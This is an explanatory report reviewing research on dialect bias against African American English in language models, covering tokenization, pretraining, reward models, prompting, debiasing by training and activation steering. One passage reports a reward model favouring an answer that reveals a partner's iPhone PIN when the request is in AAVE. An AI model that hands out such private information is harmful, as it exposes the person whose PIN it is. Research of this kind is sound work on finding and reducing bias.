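A model may acquire dialect bias when it first learns from text, during later training, or through the way a company uses it. A company that tries to fix the bias at one stage may miss bias that comes from another. *The Dialect Tax* follows matching AAVE and SAE texts through all these stages. It measures how well models process AAVE, not how they describe its speakers, so its results are only indirect evidence of how stereotypes arise.

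### Cutting text into tokens

A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, builds its vocabulary from the most common character sequences in a large collection of text. Most of that text is in standard English, so "building" may be one token while "buildin'" becomes three: "build", "in" and an apostrophe. In the paired tweets from the 2024 experiment, the AAVE versions averaged 0.07 more tokens per word than the SAE versions, or about seven more per 100 words.

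Unusual token splits could affect a probe's results. If the fragments of "buildin'" occur mostly in song lyrics and mocking dialogue, they might make unflattering adjectives more probable. But token count is a poor predictor of how a model treats a dialect. Indian and Singaporean English need fewer tokens than the matching SAE text, yet Amazon's shopping assistant gave more wrong answers in both dialects than in SAE.

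*The Dialect Tax* directly tested the effect of splitting by making nine models process reasoning problems one character at a time. The accuracy gap between SAE and AAVE widened in five models and narrowed in four, so the way a trained model's input is split is probably not the main cause. However, all nine models had been trained on ordinary tokens, so the test cannot rule out harm from tokenization during training.

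The same experiment measured the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a text. A simple classifier used these numbers to identify whether a problem was in AAVE or SAE, and was right at least 99 per cent of the time with ordinary tokens and at least 86 per cent with single characters. The activations therefore contain information about dialect even when the model is solving a maths problem, where dialect is irrelevant. This does not prove that the information affects the answer, but it could affect any word the model later produces about the writer. Researchers could use the same method to check whether a model distinguishes SAE from Nigerian Standard English.

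### The first training

A model first learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. Little of that text is in AAVE, partly because filters remove a disproportionate amount of AAVE text. According to *Data Caricatures*, one such filter is the list of banned words that developers used to clean C4, a large collection of web pages. Filtering with such a list removes friendly uses of a word along with insults.

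*The Dialect Tax* measured how well nine models predicted the text of the reasoning problems before any post-training. All nine did worse on the AAVE versions. On average, they gave the correct next token a probability about 1.75 times as high in SAE as in AAVE.

The experiment also compared what the models would learn from each version. A text's gradient is the set of small changes to every model parameter that would make the text easier to predict. Gradients that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1, and unrelated ones have a similarity near 0. The table shows the average similarity between the gradient of an SAE problem and the gradients of other texts.

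| Text compared with the SAE problem | Similarity |
|---|---|
| A different problem in SAE | 0.57 |
| The same problem with a few characters swapped | 0.50 |
| The same problem with 15 per cent of characters missing | 0.36 |
| The same problem in AAVE | 0.35 |
| The same problem in alternating capitals | 0.29 |

Training on an SAE problem would thus change a model more like training on a different SAE problem than like training on the same problem in AAVE. The test doesn't show that AAVE is harder for models to learn from, although *The Dialect Tax* concludes that it is. Text in alternating capitals keeps every word the same but scores lower than AAVE, which suggests that the measure depends mostly on how a text is written and only slightly on what it means. A model might learn a lot from the AAVE version, but about the dialect rather than the problem.

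The result suggests that what a model learns from SAE may transfer poorly to AAVE. Training a model to be respectful using SAE examples might therefore have less effect when the input is in AAVE. This could help explain why GPT-4's responses were complimentary when a prompt named Black people and insulting when one quoted AAVE. It remains a hypothesis, because the gradients came from maths and logic problems, and *The Dialect Tax* did not train any models.

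A simpler explanation for the stereotypes themselves is that a model may have learned AAVE largely from lyrics and from writers who quote its speakers unflatteringly. None of these studies traced a stereotype to particular documents. But GPT2 and RoBERTa, which had no training on human feedback, associated AAVE with "lazy" and "stupid" in the 2024 experiment, so initial training is evidently enough to produce the bias.

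### Reward models

During post-training, developers often use a reward model, a program trained on people's preferences to score a language model's answers. They then adjust the language model to produce answers that score higher. A reward model with a dialect bias could pass that bias on to every model trained with it.

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They used a program to convert the prompts and answers into AAVE by changing grammar and spelling. The reward models picked the better answer less often when the text was in AAVE, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models.

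Some of the mistakes involved safety. Given a request in SAE for a partner's iPhone PIN, one reward model scored the answer that refused higher. Given the AAVE version, "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it scored the answer that gave the PIN higher. A developer who relied on that reward model could end up with a chatbot that was less careful with AAVE speakers.

All 17 reward models also scored the SAE version of an answer higher than the AAVE version. The evidence that they score AAVE lower when it is written by people who speak it is much weaker. On tweets and other texts by AAVE speakers, six reward models favoured the SAE translation, nine favoured the AAVE original and two showed no clear preference. Both results may partly reflect a preference for original writing over stilted translations, because the converted answers were originally in SAE and the texts by AAVE speakers were originally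 in AAVE. Those texts are also an imperfect test because they came without prompts, which reward models normally need.

When a prompt was in AAVE, all 17 still gave a higher score to an answer in SAE. Training a chatbot on those scores would lead it to reply in SAE, but many users may prefer that. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAVE speakers found a chatbot that used AAVE less trustworthy than one that used SAE.

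*The Dialect Tax* tested ten reward models by changing the dialect of the question while keeping the correct answer the same. Eight showed a significant preference, but its direction depended on the subject. On average they favoured SAE in questions about algorithms and AAVE in questions about logic and planning, and the effects were small.

A further test used the question "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" with single tokens as answers. Tokens found only in dialect texts, such as "wanna", scored higher than tokens found only in SAE texts, such as "Calculate". This result is weak evidence about dialect, because "Calculate" is a strange answer to that question regardless of one's view of SAE.

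Reward models score answers, not the people who ask. They could push a model towards writing SAE or make its safety training less reliable in AAVE, but neither effect would make it associate AAVE speakers with laziness. They more likely leave an existing stereotype in place. That would fit the 2024 finding that human-feedback training improved models' statements about Black people but did not clearly change their covert bias.

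### Comparing writers side by side

How a company uses a model can increase its bias. Kondapally and colleagues had each model rate the same tweets both alone and next to their versions in the other dialect. The models scored twelve traits, in six opposing pairs such as politeness and rudeness, from 1 (not shown at all) to 5 (shown strongly and completely). The bias generally grew when a model saw both versions at once.

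One tweet began "He is upstairs right now and I'm down here getting ready" in SAE and "He up stairs right now and I'm down here getting ready" in AAVE. When rated side by side, both versions got 3 for intelligence, but the SAE version got 2 for incoherence and the AAVE version got 5.

The researchers measured bias by dividing the average gap between the two versions by how much the gap varied from tweet to tweet. In DeepSeek-V3, this measure was 52 per cent larger on average when the tweets were side by side. A larger value can mean wider gaps or just more consistent ones, but the gaps were also wider on average.

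Kondapally and colleagues suggest that models treat opposing traits as linked, so a slight preference for one tweet both raises its politeness score and lowers its rudeness score. Another possible reason is that two tweets with the same meaning differ mainly in dialect, so a model that has to give each its own set of scores has little else to base a difference on. A landlord's software would compare messages that also differ in content, so dialect might matter less there than in this test. In two other Llama models, comparison did not consistently make the bias worse.

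A company could cheaply avoid the risk from direct comparisons by having the model assess each applicant separately and ranking the results afterwards. This would not remove the bias that appears when a model sees one message at a time.

### Instructions, roles and critics

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to be fair. Kondapally and colleagues added two sentences to their prompt for Llama 3.1 8B, explaining that people can express the same meaning in different dialects and telling the model not to let dialect influence its scores. The bias shrank for some traits, but the results depended heavily on the wording and varied from run to run.

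Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, compared three more elaborate methods. The first gave the model the role of an "unbiased linguistic analyst" who judges only content. The second told it to reason step by step about whether a judgement rested on what the person said or how they said it. The third used three stages: a model wrote an answer, a critic looked for unsupported assumptions and stereotypes, and a reviser rewrote it.

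They tested each method on 15 pairs of sentences. The tasks included choosing adjectives, names and jobs for the writer. Another language model scored every answer for bias from 1 to 10. The table shows how much higher the average score was for AAVE than for SAE.

| Model | No instruction | Role | Step-by-step reasoning | Critic and reviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.03 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
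| Llama 3.2 | 1.19 | 1.47 | 1.95 | 0.51 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.30 | −0.04 |

The role and the step-by-step reasoning helped Claude but not the other two models. Without instructions, Llama's answers favored trusting 11 of the 15 SAE writers and 7 of the 15 AAVE writers with an important task. With step-by-step reasoning, the numbers were 14 and 2. The reasoning prompt told the model to look for the influence of grammar and dialect, which may have drawn its attention to what it was supposed to ignore.

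The critic and reviser produced the smallest gap in all three models. Ullasci and colleagues call their study exploratory, and some of the differences could easily be chance, such as the one between 0.67 and 0.38 for Claude. Llama's improvement from 1.95 to 0.51 is more convincing.

The sentence pairs also have faults. One "SAE" sentence begins "Things ain't easy", and "I am exhausted" becomes "I be tired as hell" in the AAVE version, which adds a mild swear word. The model that scored the answers may have had its own dialect bias.

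A low bias score does not always mean a useful answer. When reasoning step by step, Claude sometimes refused to choose adjectives or names. Refusing to judge someone from one sentence is sensible, but a company that needs a ranking would probably look for a way around it. A critic also needs written reasons to check for stereotypes, and software that ranks applicants by the probability of "yes" doesn't write any reasons.

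### Training for equal scores

Kondapally and colleagues also tried to train the bias out of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the model to give the AAVE version of each tweet the same scores it had given the SAE version when presented on its own. They used LoRA, which adds a small set of new parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The training took about an hour.

It is hard to tell which traits improved, because the paper gives three conflicting accounts:

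| Part of the paper | Traits with less bias after training |
|---|---|
| Introduction | Intelligence, calmness, politeness, sophistication, articulation |
| Summary under the first figure | Unsophistication, stupidity, incoherence, determination, sophistication |
| Detailed results, tweets rated alone | Laziness, unsophistication, incoherence and other negative traits |

The detailed results even list intelligence, articulation and sophistication among the traits that got worse, possibly because of a mix-up over signs. The bias measure is normally positive for compliments and negative for insults, so a lower number is better for "intelligence" but worse for "laziness". The improvements in unsophistication and incoherence are the best supported, since two of the accounts report them and none contradicts them.

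When the model compared tweets side by side, the bias fell for only four traits (determination, sophistication, rudeness and aggression) and grew for the other eight. The training had used scores for single tweets, and what the model learned evidently did not carry over to these comparisons. The paper's conclusion that training significantly reduced overall bias is therefore too strong.

Training also made the model more likely to rate people. Before training, Llama refused to rate 42 per cent of the AAVE tweets and 39 per cent of the SAE tweets when they appeared alone, usually citing rules against profiling. After training, it refused about 5 and 3 per cent. The refusals had protected some writers from being rated at all, though someone who wants a fair rating tool might welcome the drop. The refusals also complicate the comparison, because the researchers left refused tweets out of the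 analysis and the trained model rated many that the original had refused.

A model that gives equal scores on a form may still treat the two writers unequally in other tasks. Kondapally and colleagues acknowledge that the training might align the scores without removing the source of the bias. They did not test whether the trained model would choose different jobs for the two writers or still give "lazy" a higher probability after AAVE.

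### Steering a model's activations

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (Wu, Emami and colleagues, 2026) examines a different problem, which is that models tend to continue AAVE text in SAE. After the opening "My Fone Kno Me So Well", for example, Mistral preferred "when I'm on hold for less than one minute, it will hang up" to the writer's own ending. Double negatives such as "ain't nobody" triggered this preference most strongly in all six models tested.

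The researchers used activation steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs. To choose where to intervene, they tested the model's layers, each of which computes new activations from those of the layer below. In 1,200 sentences, they added random noise to the numbers that represent an AAVE feature, which disrupted the model's predictions. They then restored the original activations one layer at a time. If restoring a layer repaired much of the damage, that layer was important for processing the feature. They chose the four most important layers in each model.

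Next they needed a direction in which to push. They gave each model the openings of 7,000 tweets in both AAVE and SAE and recorded the activations at the last token of each opening. The difference between the two sets of activations gave one direction for each chosen layer, pointing from SAE towards AAVE. In simplified form, steering replaces a layer's activations *h* with

*h* + *βwd*,

where *d* is the direction, *w* is larger for the more important layers, and *β* sets the overall strength. If *β* is zero, the model behaves as before. No parameters change, so a developer can switch steering off at any time.

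The researchers measured the effect by giving the models 2,000 new openings, each with two possible continuations, one in each dialect. The table shows how often each model chose the AAVE continuation after an AAVE opening.

| Model | Unchanged | Examples in the prompt | LoRA training | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 39.3% | 44.8% | 45.1% | 58.3% |
| Phi-3 | 32.6% | 42.5% | 42.7% | 56.9% |
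| Mistral | 29.5% | 36.3% | 41.6% | 50.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.8% | 51.6% | 50.9% | 66.2% |
| Gemma-3 | 42.9% | 48.4% | 51.8% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.3% | 48.1% | 53.7% | 65.4% |

Steering worked best in every model, though the models still switched to SAE between a third and half of the time. Wu and colleagues state that steering reduces bias 5 to 20 times more than prompting. That roughly fits their comparison with an instruction alone, but the instruction told models to judge only meaning and ignore dialect, so a model that followed it would have had no reason to prefer the AAVE continuation. The prompt with examples, which showed the model matching the dialect, is a fairer comparison. Steering improved on the unchanged models about three times as much as that prompt did.

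The harm to other abilities was small at the chosen strengths. Perplexity on SAE text rose by less than 5 per cent in five models, but by 19 per cent in Phi-3. Scores on a general knowledge test and a maths test changed by between −1.5 and +2.5 points. These tests had only 500 and 200 questions, so a real loss of two or three points could have gone unnoticed.

Too much steering clearly damaged performance. At full strength, Phi-4's perplexity on SAE rose from 27 to 45, and the rate at which it chose the SAE continuation after an SAE opening fell from 89 to 68 per cent. Each model needed its own setting, so a developer would have to tune each new model separately.

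Three AAVE speakers compared steered and unsteered continuations of 200 posts without knowing which was which. They judged the steered continuation a better match for the writer's dialect in 73 per cent of cases and the unsteered one in 10 per cent. They found exaggerated or stereotyped AAVE in 5 per cent of the steered continuations, compared with 35 per cent of the unsteered ones. All three were members of the research team, so it would be useful to repeat the test with outside raters.

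These results concern how a model writes, which matters to someone who wants help finishing a message in AAVE. A landlord's software has to judge the message, and the closest evidence on that is a sentiment test in which Wu and colleagues asked the models to label tweets as positive, neutral or negative. To exclude random inconsistency, they looked only at tweets that received the same label in two AAVE versions. Llama 3.1 70B also gave that label to the SAE version in 57 per cent of cases without steering and 66 per cent with it. Phi-4 improved from 77 to 87 per cent. Steering made these judgements more consistent across dialects, but the researchers did not test whether it changed how models describe the writer, so a model might write better AAVE and still call the people who use it unreliable.

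Steering also requires access to a model's activations, so a company that rents a closed model from its developer could not steer it without the developer's help.

### Plans for Nigerian Pidgin

All these remedies were designed for AAVE. A Canadian project started in 2025 aims to develop some for Nigerian Pidgin. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) and the International Development Research Centre support it, according to CIFAR's *Mitigating Dialect Bias*. Blessing Ogbuokiri of Brock University and Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari of York University direct the project, and its members include researchers at two Nigerian universities.

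Brock University says the team plans to build test sets for Pidgin, use them to look for bias in language models and develop a tool to reduce it. The team intends to involve linguists, policy-makers and Pidgin speakers in Nigeria. CIFAR describes the project's aims but reports no results.

Seyyed-Kalantari is also an author of the steering study, whose method could be adapted to Pidgin. Wu and colleagues say it needs only a list of a dialect's features and a set of matching texts. For Pidgin, the team would have to decide which written form to use, because a direction found from the BBC's spelling might work poorly on messages in everyday Naija. It would also need to test the method on judgements of Pidgin speakers, because a chatbot's better Pidgin would not help an applicant if the same model still associated them with "shady".
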